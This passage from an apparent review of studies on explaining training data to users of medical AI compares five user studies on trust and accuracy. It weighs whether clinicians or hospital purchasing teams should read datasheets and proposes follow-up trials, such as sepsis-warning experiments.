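| Boyd | More people noticed a problem, but possibly by chance | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Anik | Readers' own ratings only | Lower when the data had faults | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* | Mostly correct answers, with all displays together | Ratings only | Not measured | Not measured |
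| *EXMOS* | No significant difference | No significant difference | Higher accuracy with data and model explanations together | Not measured |
| *Explanatory Debiasing* | Tested only afterwards | Rose, without a comparison group | Slightly higher overall accuracy | Not measured |

The evidence on trust is the hardest to interpret. Of these researchers, only Anik varied the quality of the data, so only his study can show whether trust changed in the right direction. In the other studies, a rise in trust could be good or bad, depending on whether the model was trustworthy.

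None of the five studies measured patient care. In the 2023 study, participants only suggested actions for a patient on the screen. A trial could randomly assign wards to receive a sepsis model's warnings with or without a note about patients who are poorly represented in the training data, then compare how quickly staff treated those patients and how many died. The trial would need many patients, because the note would change decisions in only a few cases.

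### Who has time to read about datasets?

One objection to data explanations is that clinicians are too busy to read them, and some healthcare workers seem to agree. Of the 30 people interviewed for *EXMOS*, 13 indicated that details of data problems were crucial for medical researchers but less relevant to healthcare workers.

Some commenters on the US source attributes pointed out that the teams that buy and monitor the software can read the descriptions instead. If 300 doctors spent ten minutes each on a datasheet, that would take 50 hours, and ten minutes is hardly enough to understand one. Four people who buy and review software could spend three hours each on it, or 12 hours in total. They could also refuse to buy the model, which a doctor on the ward can't do. Bhattacharya and colleagues similarly recommend putting a short summary on the main screen and details of data problems on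 further screens for decision-makers such as lead nurses and doctors.

Some information about the data can still help clinicians. In the same interviews, 19 of the 30 interviewees considered openness about data problems important for understanding and trust. Reviewers can decide that a model is unsuitable for the maternity ward, but they can't assess every patient in advance. A doctor treating an 85-year-old would benefit from a one-line warning that the training data included few people of that age. Software could display it automatically, so the doctor wouldn't have to open the datasheet.

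The five studies tested engineers, members of the public, healthcare workers and patients, but not the people who choose software for a hospital. In a fairly cheap experiment, researchers could ask hospital purchasing teams to choose between two sepsis models with similar published accuracy, one of them trained on patients very unlike their hospital's. The researchers could give datasheets to half of the teams and count how many in each half chose the suitable model.
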